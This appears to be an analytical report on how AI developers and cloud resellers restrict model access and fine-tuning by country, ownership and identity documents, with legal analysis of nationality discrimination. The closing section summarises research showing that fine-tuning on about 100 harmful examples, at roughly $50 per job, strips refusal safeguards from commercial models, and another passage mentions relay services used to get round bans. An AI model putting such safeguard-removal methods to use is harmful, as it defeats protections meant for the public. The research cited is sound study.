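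Anthropic can also observe a customer's connections, payments and use of Claude. These are better evidence of location and conduct than of ownership. A connection from Shenzhen might come from a parent company using its subsidiary's account or from an American engineer on a business trip. A subsidiary that pays from a Singapore bank and connects from a Singapore office produces no such signal.

Otherwise, Anthropic depends on what customers tell it. Under the commercial terms, customers guarantee that they have the authority to sign and the right to submit their data, but they make no statement about their owners. They promise to follow the supported regions policy, so a barred company that signs up breaches the terms, but it doesn't have to lie on a form to do so. The terms also don't require customers to report a change of owner. A Berlin firm could sign up while its German founders own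 it, and keep using the same account after they sell 70% to the Singapore holding company a year later.

Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including proof of identity. But the clause ties those requests to the usage policy, which covers how people use Claude, and the ownership rule is in the separate regions policy. So a customer could argue that it doesn't have to hand over a list of shareholders.

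The Berlin firm's contract would be with Anthropic's Irish company, under Irish law, and an unresolved dispute would go to an arbitrator in Dublin. Even if the firm convinced the arbitrator that 42% is less than half, it could still lose access, because Anthropic can end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Anthropic can also suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating the regions policy. It therefore has little practical need to publish a counting method, though a company planning to rely on Claude would benefit from one.

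Anthropic often identifies ineligible customers only after they have paid. According to 袁, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market prospectus that about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many customers failed the ownership test.

### Claude on other companies' clouds, and the fine-tuning offered there

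Anthropic has even less information about customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, cloud services that host models from several developers. The ownership rule has covered these customers since 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. But Amazon and Google run the platforms, and under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology Anthropic supplies generally doesn't give it access to a customer's instance, including the prompts and answers. Anthropic would usually need the cloud company's help to learn who owns a customer.

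Customers could buy fine-tuning of Claude on one of these platforms, Amazon Bedrock. Amazon offered it for a single model, Claude 3 Haiku, in preview from July 2024 and in general release from November 2024. It was supervised fine-tuning, and each customer got a version of the model that nobody else could use. Anthropic doesn't appear to have sold fine-tuning to the public through its own API, or to have offered any counterpart to OpenAI's RFT.

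Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the three Claude 3 models Anthropic released in March 2024, so it was not a frontier model even then. Before September 2025, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could in principle have fine-tuned it without breaking a location rule. The ownership rule formally prohibited this, though Amazon was better placed than Anthropic to notice a violation.

By then Claude 3 Haiku was eighteen months old, and Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which customers could prompt but not fine-tune. The ownership rule cut Chinese-owned firms off from ordinary use of Claude, but it barely changed their access to customized frontier models, because Anthropic wasn't selling those to the public.

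## Which routes to customized frontier models stayed open to Chinese-owned firms?

Customers can buy access to OpenAI's models, including those it has offered for fine-tuning, from either OpenAI or Microsoft. Microsoft runs the models on its own cloud, Azure, and decides for itself which customers to accept. A Chinese company that OpenAI refuses can therefore still use the models if Microsoft accepts it.

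Chinese companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft on a large scale for ordinary purposes. Microsoft also sold reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) of those models, and announced it without barring Chinese-owned firms. But none of the reports about Microsoft's Chinese customers describes one of them fine-tuning a model.

### ByteDance's account with Microsoft

ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and has largely used OpenAI's models. Ford and Hawkins reported this in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Bloomberg, June 2026), citing people familiar with the business. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, but that includes cloud services as well as AI, so its spending on OpenAI's models must be lower than the total. Ant Group (payments), Meituan (delivery)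 and Tencent were also significant buyers of AI models on Azure.

In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told sales staff that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. Azure's AI revenue in China had roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing 400% the year before. If the 400% figure is the increase, revenue grew fivefold and then threefold, or about fifteenfold in two years.

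Microsoft's business in China started from a low base. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that China accounted for about 1.5% of the company's revenue in 2024. Total revenue that financial year was about $245 billion, so the Chinese share was roughly $3.7 billion. ByteDance's current spending would equal more than a quarter of that share.

Microsoft sells models in China under three conditions that Ford and Hawkins describe:

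- It sells only to established companies, not to individual developers, in keeping with local regulations.
- It doesn't run OpenAI's models in its data centres near Beijing and Shanghai. Customers connect over the internet to facilities in other countries, such as Singapore.
- It uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products. It doesn't monitor customers in China more closely than others.

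Under the first condition, ByteDance can buy from Microsoft but a programmer working alone in Shanghai can't. OpenAI's 2025 verification favoured different customers, since a single developer with a suitable passport could pass it. The second condition protects the weights from theft but doesn't restrict who uses the model, because a customer in Beijing gets the same answers from a server in Singapore as from one nearby.

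Ford and Hawkins could not find out how the Chinese companies use the models. Microsoft markets the models for work ranging from software development to customer service, and much of the companies' spending supports their expansion outside China. Ant Group said it develops its own models and that its core products don't rely on anyone else's.

### The contract behind Microsoft's sales

OpenAI's list of supported countries and its ID check apply to OpenAI's own services. A company that buys access to OpenAI's models through Azure signs a contract with Microsoft instead, so Microsoft's conditions apply.

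A reseller can't always decide which customers to serve, because a developer can require it to apply the developer's rules. Anthropic's ownership rule covers customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, and Microsoft doesn't sell Anthropic's models in China, though it offers Chinese companies another American developer's models.

The difference comes from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use and sell its technology. In October 2025, the two companies announced an agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. According to Ford and Hawkins, the partnership lets Microsoft set its own policies on selling the GPT models in China.

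OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft keep its models out of Chinese data centres. The agreements apparently control where Microsoft may store the weights but not which companies may use the models. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to stop Chinese companies from copying its models, which suggests that OpenAI has no contractual right to reject Microsoft's customers.

OpenAI may have more control over newer resellers. In October, *Google Cloud's OpenAI deal signals new phase in the AI race* (Tao, 2026) reported that Google's cloud customers will be able to use OpenAI's models. Whether this gives Chinese-owned firms another route depends on whether OpenAI required Google to apply OpenAI's country rules, as Anthropic requires of companies that resell Claude.

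### Another $500 million

*Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* (The Information, November 18, 2026) reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more with Microsoft, mainly to use OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI was angry about the deal, according to a summary of the report, *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from its models, but Microsoft doesn't apply the same restrictions. OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese firms were distilling its models, although the report doesn't accuse ByteDance of this.

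The deal was still incomplete the next day, when Lü (2026) reported in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that ByteDance was already spending nearly $1 billion a year. Spending the extra $500 million within a year would raise that by about half. According to Lü, Microsoft believes ByteDance mainly uses the models for tasks such as software development. Microsoft has an interest in keeping ByteDance as a customer, but its description is more specific than anything ByteDance has said publicly.

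The talks came as another American technology, Nvidia chips, was becoming harder for ByteDance to get. Banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would have used in a Malaysian data centre. ByteDance could use the chips to train and run its own models, whereas Azure gives it finished models that it can use immediately but can't move off the platform.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected on the day the news broke. "Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance," he said in a committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). He argued that a company with important Pentagon contracts should not supply advanced technology to one that works closely with the party. He objected to ByteDance as a customer, regardless of how it planned to use the models. The committee asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing, which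 puts political pressure on the company but doesn't block the deal.

### Buying through Singapore

Some Chinese groups don't need a reseller, because they have subsidiaries in countries that the developers serve. For example, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 the sales that Constantin described to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, even though the parent companies are all on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it says are tied to the Chinese military. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore operates under Singaporean law and can sign contracts that its mainland parent cannot, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*.

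OpenAI defended the sales, saying that it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it added, in a statement quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Google said its AI services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and acknowledged that sophisticated users can get around geographical restrictions.

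In June 2026, OpenAI had already suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, one of the three groups, after detecting suspected distillation. It also reported the matter to the US government, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. OpenAI told the Financial Times about the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it in July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

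Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list, and all three were buying through Singapore. An ownership test would have excluded them from the start, but OpenAI announced a suspension only for Alibaba, and gave suspected misconduct as the reason. This fits OpenAI's statement that nationality alone shouldn't decide access.

### How OpenAI can block Chinese companies and also supply them

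OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies because they operate in China, and its location test excludes them. A smaller number have units abroad, and OpenAI decides which of those to accept. It has supplied subsidiaries of three of the largest Chinese companies. OpenAI has said that it allows "certain companies", which implies that it refuses others, but the statement gives no criteria for the choice.

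The table shows the position for ordinary use. It doesn't cover fine-tuning.

| Seller | Company in mainland China | Singapore unit of a Chinese group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked | Open to some |
| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models | Open to established companies | Probably open, since Microsoft accepts the parents |
| Google, selling its Gemini models | Not offered | Open, subject to Google's terms |
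| Anthropic | Barred | Barred if majority Chinese-owned |

Tencent has used several of these routes. It buys AI models on Azure, and its Singapore unit has bought from OpenAI and Google.

### Fine-tuning OpenAI's models at Microsoft

Microsoft announced RFT for o4-mini in May 2025, the same month OpenAI opened it to verified organizations, and made it generally available on September 10, 2025. Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, suggested that customers could start with 100 examples and choose from several kinds of grader, including their own Python code.

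The announcement lists no ID, country or ownership requirements. Microsoft may still have checked customers at another stage, such as when they opened an Azure account. But companies didn't have to pass OpenAI's verification to use Microsoft's service.

The two regions Muralidharan listed, East US 2 and Sweden Central, are locations of Microsoft's data centres, so the list doesn't restrict where customers are located. A customer in Singapore could set up its account to use the Swedish data centre and upload its training examples from Singapore.

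Microsoft later let customers start o4-mini training from more regions. By April 2026 there were 13 across North America, Europe and Australia, and the company planned to include all its fine-tuning regions by the end of the month (Microsoft, 2026). For other OpenAI models, Microsoft's launch list for this wider service already included Southeast Asia, Azure's name for its Singapore region. Chinese companies already use Singapore to reach OpenAI's models on Azure. These facts don't show whether Microsoft would have accepted them as fine-tuning customers, but the location of its data centres wouldn't have prevented it.

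Microsoft's version of RFT became more flexible in some ways than OpenAI's original, which trained o4-mini on single answers with graders that ran on OpenAI's servers. Microsoft's April guide covers training a model to use tools, such as a program that checks whether a colleague is available to take a customer's complaint. It also lists graders based on an endpoint, a web address that receives an answer and returns a score. A company could presumably use this to grade the model with software on its own servers.

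Microsoft also offered RFT for a newer model, GPT-5, while OpenAI's public RFT service only ever covered o4-mini. Microsoft listed GPT-5 RFT as a private preview, a trial for selected customers, in its North Central US and Sweden Central regions. In May 2026 it moved the service out of preview and into "gated" general availability, which presumably still required customers to get Microsoft's approval. An approval step would let Microsoft consider a customer's country or owner.

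GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it came out in August 2025, but by May 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Even so, Microsoft's approved customers could customize a more capable reasoning model than OpenAI's own customers could.

Microsoft has probably stopped offering o4-mini training on Azure. It planned to retire the base model and end training on October 16, 2026, according to Voutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. If it kept to this schedule, GPT-5 is the only one of the two models that Azure customers can still train with RFT. Customers can use their trained versions for a year after training stops, so companies that customized o4-mini on Azure could use theirs until October 2027. OpenAI's direct customers lost theirs in October 2026.

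### Fine-tuning conditions at Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon also sell fine-tuning on their clouds. Google has offered supervised fine-tuning of several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was its most capable public model for much of 2025. Amazon has offered it for Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku and for Amazon's own Nova models.

The table compares their conditions with those at OpenAI and Microsoft. "Unclear" means a company's known sales and general terms don't settle the question for fine-tuning.

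| Fine-tuning service | Country condition | ID condition | Ownership condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RFT on o4-mini, now closed | Supported countries only | Government ID from a supported country | No published rule |
| Microsoft: RFT on o4-mini | None in the launch announcement | None in the launch announcement | None in the launch announcement |
| Microsoft: RFT on GPT-5 | Unclear | Unclear, though customers seem to need approval | Unclear |
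| Google: Gemini | Unclear, though Google sells AI services in Singapore and Hong Kong | Unclear | Unclear, though Google has supplied Chinese-owned units in Singapore |
| Amazon: Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic's supported countries only | Unclear | Majority Chinese-owned firms barred since September 2025 |
| Amazon: Nova | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A customer who can use a model may not be allowed to fine-tune it. OpenAI let some unverified customers prompt o4-mini but not train it, and Google or Amazon could make a similar distinction. The Singapore sales show that Google accepted Chinese-owned firms as customers for ordinary use, but not whether it would have let them train Gemini.

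The policies in the table affect a subsidiary and its parent differently. If the Singapore company with a majority owner in Shenzhen had wanted to train a model to sort customer complaints in autumn 2025, it could have applied to OpenAI with a Singaporean director's ID, or tried Microsoft, whose announcement contained nothing to exclude it.

The parent in Shenzhen had fewer options because OpenAI's location test excluded it, even if its managers held acceptable passports. Its most plausible way to run RFT on an OpenAI model without using its subsidiary was through Microsoft, which already sold OpenAI's models to established companies in China. The subsidiary needed Microsoft less because it had a reasonable chance of getting access from OpenAI directly.

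### No reported case of fine-tuning

None of these reports shows a Chinese-owned firm fine-tuning a frontier model through Microsoft, Google or Amazon, or through a Singapore subsidiary. Ford and Hawkins describe companies buying and using OpenAI's models but don't mention fine-tuning. The accounts of the Financial Times investigation describe access to models and services in general. The one customer Muralidharan names as a user of Microsoft's RFT is DraftWise, a legal technology start-up.

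This is weak evidence that no fine-tuning happened, because fine-tuning would be hard to spot in the figures that journalists obtained. At OpenAI's list price of $100 per hour, a thousand hours of RFT would cost $100,000, or 0.01% of $1 billion, so ByteDance could have run a large training programme without visibly changing its bill. Customers also don't need to tell anyone that they have trained a private version of a model.

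The largest Chinese customers have reasons to avoid fine-tuning OpenAI models on Azure. ByteDance, Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent all train their own models, which they can customize freely and whose weights they keep. A version of o4-mini fine-tuned on Azure stays on Microsoft's servers and stops working after Microsoft retires it, and the customer has to send its training examples to an American company. A company with its own AI laboratory would mainly want to use Azure for a task on which an OpenAI model performed much better than its own.

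A smaller Chinese-owned firm might find the service more useful. The Singapore company in our example has a narrow task, some labelled complaints and no laboratory. News reports about large technology groups probably wouldn't mention a customer that small.

If the House committee asks at the briefing it requested, Microsoft could say whether its contract lets ByteDance train OpenAI's models as well as use them.

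## Who ends up excluded?

A developer's list of supported countries excludes everyone living in a country that isn't on it, whatever passport they hold. Document and ownership checks can also exclude people and companies outside those countries. It is fairly easy to estimate how many people live in unsupported countries, but nobody has published figures for how many emigrants or foreign companies developers have turned away.

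### The two country lists

In June 2026 OpenAI supported its API in 188 places: 185 of the 193 United Nations member states, plus Taiwan, Palestine and Vatican City. The list applied to fine-tuning as well as ordinary use. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out the same eight UN members and 13 more. Anthropic's official list didn't change between May and November, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026).

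The population figures below come from adding up rounded national totals for 2025.

| Missing from | Places | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, Venezuela, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Belarus | About 1.76 billion |
| Anthropic's list only | Ethiopia, DR Congo, Myanmar, Sudan, Afghanistan, Yemen, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan, Libya, Nicaragua, Central African Republic, Eritrea | About 520 million |

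OpenAI's list therefore leaves out about 21% of the world's population, and Anthropic's about 28%. China accounts for four fifths of the people in the first row. OpenAI supports Ukraine only "with certain exceptions", presumably the areas under Russian occupation.

Most of these people would never have bought API access, so population is a poor measure of how much AI work the lists affect. The think tank MacroPolo found that 28% of leading AI researchers worked in China and 47% had taken their first degree there, based on papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. At least 19% had therefore studied in China and worked elsewhere. A location test excludes the 28% who worked in China, and a document test could also exclude some of those who worked elsewhere, if their only ID is Chinese.

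The 13 additional countries that Anthropic excludes are mostly poor, and several are at war. Their exclusion has a wider effect than it would on OpenAI's list because Anthropic's ownership rule applies to every unsupported region. If an Ethiopian bank owns most of a Kenyan payments company, the payments company can't use Claude, even though Anthropic supports Kenya. Anthropic justified the rule by citing authoritarian states such as China, and gave no separate reason for applying it to companies with Ethiopian or Congolese owners.

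### People and organizations inside unsupported countries

Organizations inside these countries are the largest excluded group and the one the rules describe most clearly. They include the local offices of foreign companies, such as the French company's Shanghai office in the earlier example.

Many people in these countries used the models anyway, and some paid for years. Users in Russia began reporting on October 1, 2026 that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). They included Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a user who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic's letters to them cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. Use of Claude in Russia was already banned, so the closures look like stricter enforcement of an old rule.

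The only estimate of the scale of these restrictions is weak. According to Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026), Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian AI company MWS AI, told the news agency TASS that up to 90% of active Claude accounts in Russia might have faced restrictions. He was counting requests for ID as well as complete closures. Kopylov doesn't work for Anthropic, and his employer may benefit if Russians stop relying on Claude.

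Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts, for all reasons, in the first half of 2026, according to 袁. It received 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans, and 42,000 of them succeeded, or roughly one in nine. The figures aren't broken down by country, and automated spam accounts could make up much of the total. 袁 believes that Chinese users supplied a large part of the $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year from customers it later found in breach, but this is a guess based on how many Chinese users complain about closures.

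An account in an unsupported country can be closed for reasons other than location. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who had kept his account for over a year, at first writing only in English to avoid attention. Anthropic then closed it because its system judged that he was under 18.

Anthropic has not added China to its list of supported countries. Claude did gain a simplified Chinese interface and the option to pay through UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and users could select China as their billing region. Some users took these changes as a sign that Anthropic wanted Chinese customers, but people in Singapore and Malaysia also read simplified Chinese and carry UnionPay cards.

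### Citizens of unsupported countries who live elsewhere

There is hardly any evidence on whether identity checks for fine-tuning exclude emigrants. A user asked about Russian IDs in the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, but OpenAI didn't answer, and the thread doesn't show whether the user tried the check.

There is more evidence about ordinary use of Claude, all of it reported by users themselves. On October 29, 2026, Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa wrote that Anthropic had suspended his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. He said he used Claude for work and personal projects and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Other holders of Russian documents described similar closures in Georgia and Armenia, where Anthropic offers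 Claude. One user said he could still export his old conversations, but his appeal failed.

The timing suggests that the passport had something to do with the closures, but it doesn't show why the passport mattered. Anthropic might have refused these customers because they were Russian, or because it took the passport as evidence that they lived in Russia. Meduza reported that the closures affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, which fits the second explanation, though a four-year visa is fairly good evidence of living in New Zealand.

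The passport may also have been only one of several grounds for the ban. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said its automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of a breach, which staff had reviewed. The letter didn't identify the signals, which could have included connections from Russia or the use of a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. Anthropic might also send the same letter to everyone it bans, in which case it is weak evidence about this user.

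Reports from Chinese passport holders make a blanket ban by nationality less likely. One subscriber told EconoTimes that Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport but later withdrew access. Another passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12, the day the new wording of Anthropic's regional policy took effect. Others passed with Chinese passports and kept using Claude. If Anthropic refused every Chinese passport, none of these users would have passed the first review. The later closures must have depended on other information or on a change in how Anthropic treated Chinese passports.

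Anthropic's published rules don't list citizenship as a reason for refusal, and the company had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza reported them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the suspensions. As of November 12, Anthropic had not published how many accounts were closed after identity checks.

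User reports can't fill this gap, because people who lose an account are much more likely to post about it than people who pass. It would be useful to look at the users in New Zealand whom Anthropic asked for ID and compare the closure rate for Russian passport holders with the rate for everyone else, but only Anthropic has the data. A large difference between users with similar connection histories would suggest that the passport mattered by itself.

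Some emigrants are excluded because of their employer. According to Meduza, Anthropic's rules bar companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees, even employees who are in a supported region. An Armenian citizen in Yerevan who works remotely for a Moscow company therefore can't use Claude, at least for that job, while a Russian citizen there who works for an Armenian company can if she passes any identity check.

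### Foreign subsidiaries and companies with new owners

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about companies that operate in a supported country but have owners in an unsupported one. OpenAI sold ordinary model access to the Singapore units of some large Chinese groups, while Anthropic excludes such units. When Anthropic introduced its rule, The Decoder cited a Financial Times report that Chinese groups were opening more and more subsidiaries in Singapore.

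The ownership rule also covers established companies that Chinese groups have bought. Geely, a Hangzhou carmaker, bought Volvo Cars in 2010 and is still its majority owner. Tencent owns Riot Games, the Los Angeles company that makes *League of Legends*. Neither company was founded to get around American restrictions, and both have large workforces in countries that Anthropic supports. As written, the rule bars both regardless of their engineers' nationality, although that doesn't mean Anthropic has refused either one.

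Small companies can fail the same test because of one shareholder. Suppose a founder living in Shenzhen owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. Under the wording in force since November 2026, the company is ineligible. If new investors then buy newly issued shares amounting to a quarter of the company, the founder's stake falls:

0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

The founder no longer owns a majority of the company, though Anthropic could still decide that the founder controls it. A majority test is therefore hardest on young companies, whose founders haven't yet sold much of their stake.

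The rule's effect on founders who have emigrated is less certain, because published accounts differ on whether an owner's country of origin matters or only their country of residence.

### Small teams whose documents fail the check

Some organizations have no connection with an unsupported country except through the ID of the person who applies. OpenAI's organization check needed only one person to succeed, so a larger staff gave a company more chances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in ten can't complete the check. One in ten people working alone would then fail to get access. A team of five in which everybody can try would fail only if all five did:

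0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This assumes that the five people's chances are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five had recently moved from the same unsupported country and had only its documents. A start-up founded by classmates from Tehran could be excluded when one founded by five people from different countries would not be.

OpenAI's requirement for a physical ID can make this worse. Britain has replaced its residence cards with online immigration records, so a Chinese researcher who has just moved to London may have a Chinese passport but no physical British document. She could apply for a British driving licence or ask a colleague to complete the check. If she has no colleagues, she has to wait for the licence, even though Britain is on both developers' lists.

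Other failures have nothing to do with nationality. Some Claude users told EconoTimes that when Anthropic asked for a second ID, they couldn't change the document type they had selected, and the support pages kept redirecting them. Location checks can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that travellers who used their device in an unsupported region may see an unsupported-country error even after they return home, and recommends clearing cookies or trying another browser. A company with a technical department can probably fix this in minutes, but it could take someone working alone a day or more.

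### Is refusal by passport discrimination?

The objection to refusing people because of their nationality is that they didn't choose it, usually can't change it quickly, and may have nothing to do with their government. Some emigrants left their country because they feared its government. On this view, a developer worried about misuse should look at what customers do.

The developers can reply that residence and ownership are different grounds from nationality. Under a location test, an American in Moscow is refused and a Russian in Auckland is accepted. An ownership test depends on who controls the company. OpenAI rejected nationality as a sufficient reason for refusal in the statement defending its Singapore sales.

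American law gives the objection some support, though mostly for people who live in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 contains the main federal ban on national-origin discrimination in serving the public, but that ban covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, so it is a poor fit for an API. Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era law, is more useful because it gives "all persons within the jurisdiction of the United States" the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Congress extended it from citizens to all persons in 1870, partly in response to California laws that restricted Chinese immigrants, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024).

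In that case Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalized American, alleged that Meta had refused to hire him because it preferred cheaper workers on temporary visas. The court let his claim proceed, reasoning that "the same" right can't mean a greater or a lesser one. One of the three judges dissented, and an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling had gone the other way. The judges disagreed about whether the law protects citizens, but Meta didn't dispute that it protects noncitizens, which is what matters for a Russian or Chinese customer in California.

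Two disputes over bank accounts are closer to the developers' checks. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022), a law firm's survey of court decisions, describes both:

- Russian nationals awaiting asylum decisions in California sued Wells Fargo, which offered some accounts, cards and loans only to citizens and permanent residents. The court refused to dismiss their claim.
- Noncitizens sued the bank BBVA, which let citizens open an account online but made them come to a branch. The Ninth Circuit held that unequal terms were enough of an injury for the case to continue.

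The rulings let the plaintiffs continue but didn't decide whether either bank had broken the law. But in the same year, a federal court in North Carolina dismissed a Section 1981 claim by a student whose internship offer Exxon Mobil had withdrawn. He was in the country under a programme for immigrants who arrived as children.

OpenAI's document test was also less strict than Wells Fargo's policy. It accepts American driver's licences and employment authorization cards, so a Russian asylum seeker in California can pass once she has one of these. A Russian who has just arrived with only a passport would have a stronger complaint, but OpenAI could still argue that it was distinguishing by country of origin, which Section 1981 generally doesn't cover unless race is also involved.

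She would face another problem if she applied on behalf of a company. A plaintiff under Section 1981 must have had, or stood to gain, rights of her own under the contract that discrimination damaged or prevented. OpenAI verifies organizations, and the organization is its customer. A founder whose passport failed the check might have no claim, because the lost contract belonged to her company. A developer who signed up in her own name would have a stronger claim.

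California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, goes further. Section 51 of the California Civil Code, known as the Unruh Act, guarantees equal services in every kind of business. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at Business Establishments* (2025) lists national origin, citizenship and immigration status among the protected characteristics. But the act protects people within the state, so it probably wouldn't help the Russian subscriber in New Zealand. It also doesn't override limits set by other laws, or limits that apply equally to people of every origin. The second exception protects a location test, because a developer applies it to Americans abroad too.

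British law covers nationality more directly. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race and prohibits businesses from refusing a service because of race. A company can't justify a refusal based directly on nationality. A general rule that puts one nationality at a disadvantage is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. British courts treat a condition as direct discrimination when it matches a protected characteristic exactly. OpenAI's document test doesn't match nationality exactly, since a Russian with a British driving licence can pass, so a British court would probably ask OpenAI to justify the test.

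The table applies these laws to customers in California or Britain, except in the first row. The entries are predictions, since none of the cases above involved an AI developer.

| Reason for the refusal | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is in Russia | Lawful, since the rule applies to every nationality | Probably outside the act's reach |
| The customer's only ID is Russian | Open to challenge | Lawful if the developer can justify it |
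| The customer is a Russian citizen | Probably unlawful, unless another law requires the refusal | Probably unlawful, unless British law requires the refusal |
| A company based in China owns the customer | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, though the developer might have to justify it |

The developers' reply works well for the location and ownership tests. It works less well for the document test, because most people's main ID comes from their country of citizenship, and it fails if Anthropic closed accounts simply because the passports were Russian. The missing explanation for the October closures therefore matters legally. Anthropic could defend itself by pointing to other evidence if it treated a passport as only one sign of where someone lives. But if it relied on the passport alone, it would have refused someone in a supported country on a ground that its own rules don't mention.

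In June 2026, a US export control order on ordinary use of two Claude models made nationality itself the ground for refusal. It applied even to Anthropic's noncitizen employees (Fortune, 2026). About 96% of the world's population isn't American, so the order excluded far more people than either developer's country list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis.

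In California, the Unruh Act's exception for rights limited by law would probably have protected Anthropic if it had followed the order and refused only foreigners. In Britain, the equivalent exception covers British legal requirements, not American ones, so Anthropic might have had to choose which country's law to break. It avoided the problem by suspending the models for everyone.

### The companies that the rules miss

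Large companies are best able to avoid exclusion, including some that the rules seem designed to stop. Chinese groups have bought ordinary access to OpenAI's models through their Singapore subsidiaries or from Microsoft.

Anthropic's ownership rule formally prohibits both of these routes. A group that wanted lawful access for a subsidiary would have to sell at least half of the subsidiary and give up control of it. That is a large sacrifice for access to a model, though a group already planning to bring in outside investors might accept it.

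Smaller customers have cheaper but riskier options. 袁 describes a Chinese market in ready-made Claude accounts and in relay services, which pass customers' requests through accounts that the relay controls. Anthropic may close any of these accounts at any time, and a relay's operator could read everything its customers send.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, a company's size and structure mattered even more. A programmer working alone in Shenzhen had no subsidiary that could apply to OpenAI, and Microsoft didn't sell to individuals there.

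## Does excluding countries make harmful fine-tuning less likely?

Refusing customers because of their country hurts harmless people, so it is justified only if it also prevents some harm. The main danger of fine-tuning is that a customer removes a model's safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Some customers might do this deliberately, for example to get help with a cyberattack, and others by accident. A country rule can only help with the deliberate cases, since an accounting firm in Ohio is as likely to remove safeguards by accident as one in Shanghai.

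### How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests before offering it to customers, but they don't usually repeat this expensive step after a customer fine-tunes it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences, points out that developers are therefore assuming the refusals will survive the customer's training. The refusals may not survive, even if the customer uploads only ordinary business data. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), data with no openly harmful content may weaken safeguards about as much as a deliberate attack.

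Researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards, but they mostly tested downloadable models or commercial services with weaker checks than today's. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and, through Amazon's cloud, Claude 3 Haiku. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples per model. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

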